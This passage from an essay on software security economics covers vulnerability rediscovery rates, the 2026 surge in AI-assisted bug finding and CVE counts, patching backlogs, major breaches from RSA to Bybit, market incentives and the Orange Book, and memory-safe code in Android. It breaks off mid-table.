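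Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied the operating system OpenBSD over 7.5 years and 15 releases. They analyzed *foundational* vulnerabilities, those already in the code when the study period began, separately so that flaws in new code could not hide a decline in the old ones. According to *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026), Ozment and Schechter found a statistically significant fall in the rate of reports, but the median lifetime of these vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years. This is better evidence than Rescorla's because it follows a single body of code. It suggests that people were using up the old flaws, but slowly, even though OpenBSD's developers care more about security than most.

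### How often two people find the same flaw

Fixing a vulnerability helps only if an attacker has found it or would have found it later. Publishing the fix also has a cost, because it tells attackers how to break into machines whose owners have not installed it. Rescorla compared the two effects. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw, *C*₁ the cost of attacks while it remains secret, and *C*₂ the cost of attacks after it becomes public. Publication reduces the expected loss only if

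*p* (*C*₁ + *C*₂) > *C*₂

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, *p* has to exceed 80%. Faster patching lowers *C*₂ and makes publication more attractive.

Two studies in 2017 estimated how often such rediscovery happens. RAND, a research institute, examined more than 200 zero-days from a private collection and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a collection in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities, many of them in browsers, and estimated that a second person independently finds 15% to 20% within a year. At constant rates, half of a secret collection would be rediscovered in about 12 years by RAND's estimate and in three or four years by the other.

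The difference probably comes from the samples. Flaws that stay in a private collection are likely to be unusually hard to find, while many people look for flaws in popular browsers. Geer and Callas quote RAND's conclusion, based on its small overlap, that vulnerabilities are either dense or very hard to find. They add that vulnerabilities might be sparse in any given amount of code while the total grows faster than researchers can search it.

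AI tools have probably increased the overlap. Kundu reports in *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports* that in May 2026 Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, complained of "enormous duplication" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Duplicates suggest a small supply when people search independently. If two such people each find 100 bugs, with ten in common, there are probably about 1,000 in all. But two people who use the same tool may report the same 100 bugs however many there are.

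Duplication still helps a defender who acts first, because fixing the bugs a popular tool finds also removes those an attacker would find with it. A defender who waits has less time than before, because attackers can use the tool to find the same bugs.

### New code refills the supply

Both Anderson's example and Ozment and Schechter's result concern flaws that are already in the code. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, adds the new ones in an equation for the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities, *U*:

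d*U*/d*t* = *η* − *d* − *χ*

Here *η* is the rate at which programmers introduce vulnerabilities, *d* is the rate of discovery, and *χ* is the rate at which vulnerabilities disappear without anyone finding them, for example when engineers delete old code. Discovery is proportional to *U*, the number of vulnerabilities left, so *d* = *kλU*, where *λ* is the normal discovery rate per vulnerability and *k* is the factor by which AI speeds it up. The supply stops changing when *U* = (*η* − *χ*) / *kλ*. Faster searching therefore leaves fewer vulnerabilities, but it never removes them all while programmers introduce them faster than they disappear by accident.

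Suppose programmers add 100 vulnerabilities a year and people find them at a rate of 10% of the undiscovered supply per year. If we ignore *χ*, the supply settles at 1,000. If AI then makes discovery ten times faster, people at first find vulnerabilities at a rate of 1,000 a year. The rate falls to about 220 after two years and eventually returns to 100, with 100 vulnerabilities left undiscovered instead of 1,000.

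The company in this example also has to fix the flaws it finds. If it can fix 300 a year, its backlog of known flaws grows for 18 months to about 400, and it does not clear the backlog until the fifth year. Faghani's condition for avoiding a permanent backlog is that the long-run rate of findings that need action stays below the rate of repair. The company meets this condition, but it would not if AI also led its programmers to add ten times as many flaws. It would then keep finding 1,000 a year, and the backlog would never stop growing.

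These numbers are invented, and Faghani's results come from simulations rather than real companies. The equation still helps interpret the events of 2026, because it shows that discoveries can surge whether the supply of bugs is shrinking or growing.

### The surge of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, and gave access to selected organisations, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that a single release, Firefox 150, included fixes for 271 bugs found by the model. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In total, it fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March.

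Some of the bugs in this wave were 15 or 20 years old, and others were in code that Mozilla and outsiders had tested heavily. So earlier searches had not come close to exhausting the supply, even in a program whose makers took security seriously. But a bug rated high isn't necessarily enough for an attack. Mozilla gives memory errors that rating if they might be exploitable, and doesn't build an exploit to check. An attacker also usually needs to combine several bugs to take over the browser.

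Mozilla also found an example of the wholesale fix Anderson had hoped for. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's protective barriers by altering objects that privileged code relied on. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case separately. In the logs, the AI repeatedly tried this route and failed.

Mozilla's monthly chart ends in April, and the company wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. If repeated searches with equal effort and equally capable tools found fewer and fewer bugs, that would be good evidence that the supply was running out. The sharp rise in the chart mainly shows that the tools had improved.

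Research on the Linux kernel shows how much the number of flaws found depends on the search method. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students at Arizona State University found about 300 flaws with older GPT models, which they compared with the 479 that a newspaper reported Mythos had found. Changing how they organised the models' work raised their total to about 600, and training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities raised it to about 1,000. An estimate of the supply based on where the first method stopped finding flaws would have been far too low. By the end, the team was finding flaws faster than it could write proper reports and propose fixes.

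There were early signs of progress in one part of the kernel by November. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* describes a message in which Torvalds relayed a claim from the maintainer of BPF, a component that runs small programs inside the kernel, that fixes there were arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point. He gave no counts, as LinuxStans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* points out. BPF had also used AI to review changes for some time, so fewer new bugs may have entered the code. If the claim is right, the backlog of known bugs is shrinking, but that doesn't show that unknown bugs are running out.

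The most widely quoted figure of the year, the total number of CVEs, is less informative. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 on 13 November. Another count, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. In February, FIRST, an association of security teams, had predicted about 59,000 for the year, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), though FIRST had allowed for a much higher number.

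VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the total also depends on how organisations record vulnerabilities. Mozilla filed 316 of the bugs it fixed in Firefox 150 under three CVEs. Other organisations were adding old vulnerabilities to the catalogue, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). A fall in the total wouldn't prove that bugs are running out either, since it often happens only because the people who process reports are ill or on holiday.

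The number of flaws that attackers use would be a better guide. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) cites VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit a stable share of vulnerabilities, about 1.4%. Since the number of recorded vulnerabilities has doubled, a stable share means about twice as many exploited flaws. VulnCheck also found that the median time from publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. So far these figures give no sign that attackers are running out of flaws to exploit.

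### Whether defects are finite

Mozilla nevertheless expects to win, arguing in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that developers can finally find them all. Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert work looking for one bug, while automated tools missed many of the bugs that experts could find. According to Mozilla, Mythos can find every kind of vulnerability that human experts can, and hasn't found any that an expert couldn't have found. If finding bugs takes little effort for everyone, attackers gain less from spending months on one.

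In the same month, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos claimed to have proved that software vulnerabilities are infinite. Their proof uses a 622-line C program called the Vulnerability Factory, which contains 11 deliberate vulnerabilities. Each time it runs, it writes a new module containing five more. After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* vulnerabilities, so the total grows without limit as *k* increases.

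The proof depends on what counts as a distinct vulnerability. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos define a vulnerability by its component, type and parameters, and count two as distinct if the components or the parameters differ. A module that can overflow a 16-byte buffer and another that can overflow a 17-byte buffer therefore contain two distinct vulnerabilities, even though a programmer could prevent all future copies by correcting one template. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos reply that the CVE rules count flaws in separate components separately, and that each module could be fixed without touching the others. That is a reasonable defence of the count, but it doesn't show that a defender faces an endless series of different problems.

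The number of vulnerabilities is also finite at any given time, because the infinite set includes modules that the program has not yet written. In Faghani's terms, the Factory shows that *η* can stay above zero forever, but not that *U* is ever infinite. The definition also leaves out what the system's owner forbids, and someone who runs the Factory presumably wants the flawed code it writes.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos concede that it may be possible to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered program, so their result doesn't contradict Mozilla's claim about Firefox. A release contains a finite amount of code, and so a finite number of places to correct.

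But Mozilla's claim that bugs are finite doesn't establish much either, because Anderson's million bugs were also finite. Its claim that developers can find them all matters more, but the evidence for it is weaker. Even if a tool matches the best human experts, any bugs that both miss will remain. Mozilla could not be sure it had found every bug, because no general procedure can detect every flaw. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code may become too complicated for people to understand, in which case the difficulty of finding bugs could grow as fast as the tools improve.

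*Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from ISRG, a non-profit organisation that runs internet security projects, takes a more moderate view. It agrees that a program has a finite number of vulnerabilities but doubts that anyone could know when none were left, or keep it that way, since even a fix can introduce a new flaw. Its author, Josh Aas, guesses that well-resourced projects could remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. If the remaining 5% were no harder to find than the rest, an attacker would have to search 20 times as long for each one, which would be a large improvement even with many flaws left.

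Aas expects this only from projects with the means and the motivation. He thinks the great majority of other projects will become extremely vulnerable, because attackers can use the same tools. If he is right, AI increases the share of insecurity that comes from incentives, because a program's safety will depend more on whether anybody pays to search for its bugs.

### Fixing takes longer than finding

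Finding a bug makes users safer only after someone has confirmed it, written a patch and persuaded them to install the patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives figures from a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May, Mythos had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and estimated that 6,202 were of high or critical severity. Reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. Of these, about 91% were real and 62% were confirmed as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to the maintainers, who had patched 75.

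The number of patches is low partly because many of the reports were recent and developers normally get 90 days to respond. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies using another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Money would help, since Mozilla needed more than 100 people to write and review its fixes, and few volunteer projects have that many.

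Some users will never receive a patch. Clubic describes a controller for supermarket refrigerators whose manufacturer stopped issuing fixes in March 2026. After VulnCheck published 14 vulnerabilities in it, the first attempted attack came within two hours. In his comparison, Rescorla assumed that a fix is released with the announcement. When no fix is coming, publication helps attackers, and owners have no patch to install.

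Installing patches quickly has its own risks. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its regular July update and more than 1,000 in November. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help with patching, according to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026). They also list outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week in November, and cite reports that hurried patches caused them. The timing alone doesn't establish the cause. But if the reports are right, even an organisation that would bear the whole cost of a breach could reasonably delay a patch to test it.

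## Breaches of defenders who had money and motive

Since 2010, attackers have breached organisations that could afford good security and had strong reasons to want it. They have got into a company that sells login security, a company that investigates breaches, and a cryptocurrency exchange that held up to $20 billion of its customers' money. They have also obtained hacking tools that apparently belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Such breaches would be rare if weak incentives were the whole explanation for insecurity. However, a breach supports the explanation that security is technically difficult only if no known, affordable measure would have prevented it.

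### Attacks that arrived before any patch

In 2011 attackers breached RSA, the division of the technology company EMC that sold SecurID tokens, which generate login codes. They emailed only four RSA employees, according to eWeek's *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*. One of the four retrieved the message from a junk folder and opened the attached spreadsheet, which contained a zero-day exploit for Adobe Flash, according to CRN's *RSA SecurID Breach Blamed on Phishing Campaign*. Adobe announced the flaw on 14 March and patched it on 21 March, after the attack on RSA, so even a company that installed every patch on the day of release would have been vulnerable.

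The security company F-Secure reports that the attackers apparently worked their way from the computer infected by the spreadsheet to RSA's critical SecurID data. RSA could probably have prevented this by keeping the data on machines that ordinary staff computers could not reach, which is inconvenient but well understood. Technical difficulty therefore explains the initial break-in better than it explains the theft of the SecurID data.

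*RSA SecurID Breach Cost $66 Million* (Schwartz, 2011) reports that EMC spent $66 million dealing with the breach between April and June. Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor and RSA customer, replaced 45,000 tokens in two weeks (IEEE Spectrum, *RSA Tries to Quell Customer Anger by Offering New Security Tokens*), and RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on Lockheed. A defence contractor's secrets can be worth far more than $66 million to a foreign government, so an attacker could have had good reason to outspend RSA even if RSA had spent exactly the right amount to protect itself.

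Attackers reached the security company FireEye in 2020 through malicious code they had hidden in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by its supplier SolarWinds. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. FireEye's business was investigating breaches, and it uncovered the operation while looking into the theft of its own security-testing tools. It had followed standard security advice by installing an official update from its supplier. Customers could have limited the damage by stopping Orion from contacting unfamiliar addresses, but only SolarWinds could have kept the malicious code out of the update.

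### Known precautions that nobody took

Microsoft's 2023 breach looks much more like neglect. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government. A China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations and in about 500 related personal accounts, and downloaded some 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

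Microsoft's email service admits anyone who presents a valid token, a digital pass signed with one of Microsoft's secret keys. Storm-0558 had obtained a key from 2016 and used it to sign its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a programming error the service also accepted it for company and government accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and had stopped after the procedure led to a major outage. It also had no system to warn staff that a key was old.

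The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Its best evidence is a comparison with other cloud companies. Google recorded most of the tokens it issued so it could recognise forgeries, and Amazon gave each customer separate keys. Each protection the Board recommended was already in use by at least one major provider, so Microsoft could not claim that nobody knew how to build them.

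However, the theft of the key remains unexplained. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and still had no answer nine months later. The Board could therefore show that Microsoft could have used known methods to make a stolen key useless or to detect its use, but not that it could have prevented the theft.

Most of the harm fell on Microsoft's customers, as the incentive explanation would predict. The State Department noticed the intrusion only because it had paid extra for detailed access logs, which the British victims lacked. But Google, Amazon and Oracle worked under much the same laws and also sold services to customers who would suffer from a breach, so weak liability alone can't explain why Microsoft did worse. Google had rebuilt its login systems after a 2009 breach, which its investigators later linked to Storm-0558. Microsoft was still running a consumer login system designed more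 than 20 years earlier. The outage shows that changing such a system was risky, so some technical difficulty contributed to the neglect.

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had even less excuse, because a patch was already available for the flaw its attackers used. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how they stole records on about 148 million Americans in 2017. Equifax's staff began patching at once but missed an old web application. The attackers got in two months later, and the company took about eleven weeks to notice.

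An audit years before the Equifax breach found eight deficiencies in how the company handled patches. The auditors recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of its machines, but Equifax did not act in time. It eventually paid at least $380 million in compensation, about $2.60 for each person whose records the attackers took.

The NSA had a stronger motive than any of these companies, since its work depends on secrecy. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools that apparently came from the agency. The NSA had already drawn up 40 measures to control people with privileged access after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked secret documents in 2013. The Pentagon's inspector general audited seven of them and found that the agency had fully or partly carried out four, according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017). The New York Times, quoted in Schneier's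 *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, reported that the agency had not consistently locked racks of servers holding highly classified data and had not meaningfully reduced the number of privileged users.

These failures may have had nothing to do with the Shadow Brokers. Public evidence does not establish how the tools got out, and Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools*, presumes that the theft took place in 2012 or 2013, around or before Snowden's leak. The audit shows that an organisation can have money, expertise and a recent disaster and still leave a server rack unlocked. The agency as a whole wanted security, but improving it would have required some manager to take access away from colleagues who found it useful.

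Other people suffered much of the damage. One of the leaked tools, EternalBlue, helped the WannaCry attack of 2017 spread to hundreds of thousands of computers. Murphy and Stone put the economic loss at more than $4 billion, although victims sent only about $250,000 in ransom. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the NSA had used EternalBlue for five years, while Microsoft's customers remained exposed to a flaw the agency knew about. Yet Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, so most victims could have avoided the attack by installing it.

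The same leak is also evidence of how hard flaws are to find. By Schneier's count, it included five serious Windows flaws that were still zero-days at the presumed time of the theft. Outsiders had discovered only one of them by early 2017, when the NSA told Microsoft about the rest. One in five over roughly four years is a little over 5% a year, close to the 5.7% that RAND estimated from its private collection. Five flaws are far too few to give a reliable rate, and Schneier could not count anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. Still, Microsoft had missed four serious flaws for years despite its money.

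### A loss that fell on the owner

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit stored the money with free software from a company called Safe, and each large transfer needed approval from Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two colleagues. According to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, the thieves compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the software. Zhou then approved what looked like a routine transfer but gave the thieves control of the account. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that investigators found no sign of a break-in to Bybit's own systems.

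One security firm called the loss "completely preventable". Charles Guillemet of Ledger thought Safe's product suited hobbyists better than exchanges, but Ledger sells a competing product. Zhou's admission that he should have paid more attention is better evidence, since he had no rival product to sell. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* adds that Bybit kept using Safe's software despite knowing that it was incompatible with another of Bybit's security services.

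Others thought the attack was harder to foresee. The researcher samczsun, of the investment firm Paradigm, wrote that nobody had considered or prepared for this level of sophistication, according to the crypto news site Blockworks. American Banker reports that checking a transaction by hand before signing it is also difficult. A more specialised product would probably have made the theft harder, but the same attackers could have targeted its supplier too.

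Bybit nevertheless had a strong financial reason to pay for better protection. If it had put the chance of such a theft at only 1% a year, its expected loss would have been $15 million a year. Under Gordon and Loeb's rule, it could have justified spending up to about $5.5 million a year on prevention. Bybit could not pass the loss on to its customers, because after the theft it had to borrow from other firms and draw on its reserves to meet their withdrawals.

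Neither explanation fits Bybit's failure well. The company bore the loss, and better protection was probably available at a price worth paying, but its managers seem to have misjudged the risk. In the counterfactual test, mistakes like this would remain if incentives were corrected, but they should not count as technical difficulty, because training, inspection or a required minimum standard might remove them without new research.

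| Case | Root cause | Would a known, affordable measure have stopped it? | Who bore the loss | What the attacker invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | Zero-day in an emailed spreadsheet | Not the entry; isolating the token data might have stopped the theft | RSA's parent company and its customers | A zero-day and a simple email |
| NSA tools, leaked 2016–17 | Not publicly established | Unknown for the theft; a free patch for most WannaCry victims | The NSA, then hospitals and firms worldwide | Unknown |
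| Equifax, 2017 | Missed patch on an old application | Yes | Mostly the people whose records leaked; Equifax paid at least $380 million | A state-backed team, but a publicly known flaw |
| FireEye, 2020 | Malicious code in a supplier's update | Tighter network limits might have contained it | FireEye and SolarWinds's other customers | A long operation by an intelligence service |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Stolen signing key and a faulty check | Yes for the use of the key; unknown for its theft | Email customers | A skilled group active for over 20 years |
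| Bybit, 2025 | Supplier's altered software misled the signers | Probably | Mainly Bybit | A state-backed team and code written for this one target |

In four of these cases, a supplier's failure exposed a customer with more at stake. Lockheed depended on RSA, FireEye on SolarWinds, the State Department on Microsoft, and Bybit on Safe. These breaches therefore partly reflect the suppliers' incentives, however strong the customers' motives were.

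### What a list of breaches leaves out

Official reports rarely cover failed attacks, so a list of breaches can make companies that stop almost every attack look hopeless. Suppose 100 companies each face 50 serious attacks a year, and each attack independently has a 1% chance of succeeding. The companies will stop about 4,950 of the 5,000 attacks, but about 40 companies will still suffer at least one breach. If the chance of success is 0.1% instead, only about five will.

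People can just as easily overrate a company that has never had a breach. Murphy and Stone argue that many companies have escaped only because there were too few skilled attackers to bother with them. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Many of these businesses may never have been breached, but that is weak evidence that their defences would survive a determined attack.

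Hindsight distorts the evidence too. An investigator who looks for a neglected precaution after a breach will nearly always find one, because every large organisation has neglected something. Murphy and Stone consider Equifax's bad habits common even among well-known businesses. Equifax's missed patch may have been essential to the attack, but it does not show that the company was more careless than similar companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board's finding against Microsoft is more convincing because the Board also examined competitors.

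A company's wealth is also weak evidence of how much money and authority its security staff have. Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits, but it split operations and security between two executives whose teams communicated badly. To use such a company as evidence of what money can achieve, a researcher needs to know how much the security team received and whether it could overrule anyone.

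### Programs that hold money

A *smart contract* is a program that holds money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and pays it out according to fixed rules. A thief who finds a flaw in one may be able to empty it within minutes. The loss is immediate, obvious and easy to measure, so smart contracts offer a clearer test of the effect of motive than corporate networks do.

Smart contracts have not become safe, even though their developers have strong motives to secure them. Thieves exploited flaws in contracts to take about $610 million from Poly Network in 2021 and $320 million from Wormhole in early 2022, although the Poly Network thieves later returned nearly all of what they took. If careful programmers could easily avoid such flaws, contracts holding hundreds of millions of dollars should have been among the first to be free of them.

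Smart contracts are an imperfect test of incentives, because the people who write them often look after other people's money. Their company can lose no more than it is worth, and its users lose the rest. When the exchange Mt. Gox filed for bankruptcy in 2014, some 24,000 customers lost access to their funds. Attackers also have an unusually strong motive, since they can profit from a flaw immediately and can usually read the code, so heavy losses may partly reflect how hard they search.

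Thieves also often steal cryptocurrency without exploiting a flaw in the contract's code. They used stolen keys to take about $540 million from Ronin and $530 million from Coincheck, and at Bybit they tricked the people who held the keys. The Oman Observer describes six large cryptocurrency thefts totaling roughly $4 billion. Flaws in contracts account for about $930 million of that, or 23%. Six famous thefts are not a representative sample, but they suggest that flawless contracts would have prevented only a minority of these losses.

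### Signs that defence works

Some defenders have held out against capable attackers. RSA's chairman described the operation against Lockheed as an *attempted* attack, even though the attackers had information stolen from RSA, which made Lockheed's login tokens. In a research programme called HACMS, the US defence research agency DARPA gave professional attackers control of the camera software on an unmanned helicopter that ran the seL4 kernel, and they could not get from there to the flight controls. But they had weeks rather than years, and there were no employees they could trick into opening a malicious spreadsheet.

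Even incomplete defences force attackers to work harder. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, Storm-0558 turned almost immediately to phishing, or tricking people into giving up access. Microsoft believes an earlier disruption of the group's network forced it to use servers that were easier to identify. According to CSIS, North Korean hackers now pose as recruiters and build trust with their targets because better security has made ordinary phishing emails less effective.

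Exploit prices are a rough measure of this effort. Zerodium, a broker that bought exploits to resell to governments, advertised payouts of up to $1 million for a remote attack on an iPhone in 2015 and up to $2 million in 2019. Another broker, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in 2024. Prices may have risen because Apple's work made iPhones harder to attack, because more governments wanted to buy exploits, or both. Advertised prices may also differ from what brokers pay.

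Most criminals can't afford such an exploit at $5 million, and it is too expensive to use on ordinary people. That price would not deter a government that badly wanted one person's messages, or thieves who expected to steal as much as the $1.5 billion they took from Bybit, which is 300 times the price of the exploit.

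## Whether incentives made secure software harder to build

Most defenders work with designs they inherit. Bybit had no say in how Safe built its software, and the attackers who breached Microsoft in 2023 exploited a login system that was more than 20 years old. Past incentives may have made such designs harder to secure. Proving this requires evidence that a bad design had a commercial motive and that a better one was known and affordable at the time.

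### Why a company may rush even when it pays for the damage

In his 2001 paper, Anderson gives three reasons why software markets tend to have one winner: a product is worth more when more people use it, the first copy may cost millions while later ones cost almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. A company that gets ahead early therefore tends to stay ahead, and Anderson considers it perfectly rational to ship a product quickly and get it right by version 3.

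The race can distort decisions even when the winner has to pay for every breach. Suppose two equal companies compete for a market worth $1 billion to the winner. Each can ship now, with a design that will later cause $150 million of damage, or spend six more months on a secure one. If only one of them waits, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 30%. The law makes the winner pay for all the damage, so a company can expect these profits:

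| | Rival ships now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company ships now | $425 million | $595 million |
| Company waits | $300 million | $500 million |

Shipping now pays better whatever the rival does, so both companies ship. Each expects $425 million, although each could have expected $500 million if both had waited. Most of what a company loses by waiting alone goes to its rival, so society loses much less than the company does. Waiting is better whatever the rival does only when the damage exceeds $400 million. These numbers are invented, but the example shows a gap in the counterfactual test. Even if companies had to bear their losses, the race would continue, so some insecurity would still come from incentives.

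Platform vendors may also neglect security to avoid driving away other programmers. A platform such as Windows is worth little without applications, and strict security makes applications harder to write. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but they often made no difference because most applications ran with administrator privileges. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) attributes this weak security to Microsoft's competition with the Mac and OS/2 rather than to careless engineers.

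Giving programs administrator privileges is hard to reverse. Once thousands of programs expect those privileges, a version of Windows that withholds them will break some of those programs, and the customers who own them will blame Windows. Applications keep customers on a platform, so its vendor can't easily drop the old interfaces those applications need.

New features make the problem worse, because customers can see a feature but not the flaws that come with it. Anderson adds that companies often choose an obscure proprietary design over a well-studied standard one, because it is harder for customers to leave and for competitors to copy.

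Anderson argues from economic theory and examples, and does not compare markets with and without a race for customers. OpenBSD allows a rough comparison, because its developers care a great deal about security and are not competing to sell a platform. They still work mainly in C, and the old flaws in their code typically took years to find. A race for customers can't be the direct cause of these problems. It may be an indirect cause, since OpenBSD descends from Unix and its users want to run programs that other people wrote for similar systems.

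### The Orange Book and the VAX security kernel

The US military tried to get industry to build a safer alternative. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces the effort to an expert report that began to circulate in 1970. The report warned that existing technology could not protect classified data on a computer that people without security clearance also used. In 1972 another panel, led by James Anderson (not the Cambridge Anderson) and Ted Glaser, proposed a small component that would check every attempt to read or change data, protect itself from tampering, and be simple enough for engineers to analyse completely. The panel estimated that the lack of such systems cost $100 million a year.

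Project Guardian set out to rebuild Multics, an advanced operating system of the time, around a component of this kind. Some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and their headquarters never fully supported the funding. The project collapsed in 1976, early in the design phase. Some research continued, and by the late 1970s the defence research agency ARPA was paying for at least four other secure operating systems.

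In 1983 the Department of Defense published criteria for rating the security of commercial products, known as the Orange Book. The ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. To earn an A1, a vendor had to show mathematically that the system's design obeyed a security policy, typically one that kept secret data from people without clearance. The vendor did not have to prove that the code followed the design. The Orange Book's developers expected companies to start at C2 and move up as the market grew.

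Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, sought an A1 rating for a security kernel for its VAX computers. According to Karger, Zurko and colleagues, who developed it, the kernel divided one computer into several isolated virtual machines and controlled what they shared. Customers could keep Digital's ordinary operating systems and the applications written for them. Digital conceived the project in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and began full trials with outside users in late 1989. The trials went well, and the developers were confident the kernel would earn the rating.

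Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, attributes the decision to too small a market. Export controls would probably have interfered with many sales, even to close allies. By then, the VAX model that the kernel ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. The team had also left out support for Ethernet, a common way of connecting computers, to save time. Meanwhile, customers were moving from large shared machines to workstations. Digital had plans to address these problems but did not expect sales to cover the cost.

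Honeywell had a similar experience with SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating. The company sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with a B3. Lipner's table of evaluations from 1984 to 1998 counts some products more than once, and only four of its 76 entries are at A1. Government buyers would ask for strong security and then waive the requirement.

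The delays and the weak demand reinforced each other. Proof and evaluation took years, so a secure product was out of date by the time it reached the market. Few people bought it, which raised the cost of each copy and put off more buyers. One project, LOCK, survived by becoming more specialised (Smith, 2001, *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*). It began as research into a system that would meet or exceed the A1 requirements, and over seven years its developers turned it into a product called the Standard Mail Guard.

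Technical difficulty also contributed to the Orange Book's failure. In one of the few successful proofs of program code from that period, specialists each verified perhaps two to six lines per working day. At that rate, proving the nearly 50,000 statements of the VAX kernel would have taken roughly 40 to 115 person-years, and probably fewer than 200 people had the training to do such work. This helps explain why the Orange Book required only proofs about the design.

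The security policy was a poor fit for many users. A Navy experiment found that an email system built on it was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems usable by allowing exceptions, but the exceptions weakened the mathematical guarantee. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book led researchers into "blind alleys". He also reports that evaluated products were no safer under attack than others. Most of the evaluated products had ratings well below A1, however, so this is weak evidence about the VAX kernel.

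The history therefore supports a limited version of the claim that incentives created the difficulty. Digital could build a well-isolated system in the 1980s, but too few customers wanted it. Even some government agencies with secrets to protect were reluctant, and they had good reasons to prefer a faster computer with a network connection.

The more lasting damage was probably that engineers lost chances to learn. Lipner found no new projects aiming for B2 or above after the government shifted its emphasis to C2. The engineers on Blacker, a network security system that earned an A1 rating in 1991, had become much better at proofs with practice. If demand had continued, proof might have become affordable earlier, though nobody knows how much earlier.

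### Why safe new code lowers the total

Memory-safety errors are a better test case because a remedy now exists and a large company has used it for years. In 2019, Microsoft attributed about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year to these errors. Google reported the same share for serious bugs in its Chrome browser in 2020.

Since 2019 Google has prioritized memory-safe languages for new Android code. One of them, Rust, is fast enough to replace C and C++. According to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*, memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24%. The 68% in the title is the fall in the share, while the number fell by more than three-quarters. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share dropped below 20% in 2025.

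Google achieved this without rewriting all its old code, because the number of old flaws falls by itself if nobody adds new ones. Suppose it halves every three years. After *t* years the fraction left is

(1/2)^(*t* / 3)

After three years half the flaws remain, and after six years a quarter.

The table compares four policies over six years for a hypothetical product with 1,000 memory-safety flaws, where new code adds flaws exactly as fast as old ones disappear.

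| Policy | Flaws after six years |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1,000 |
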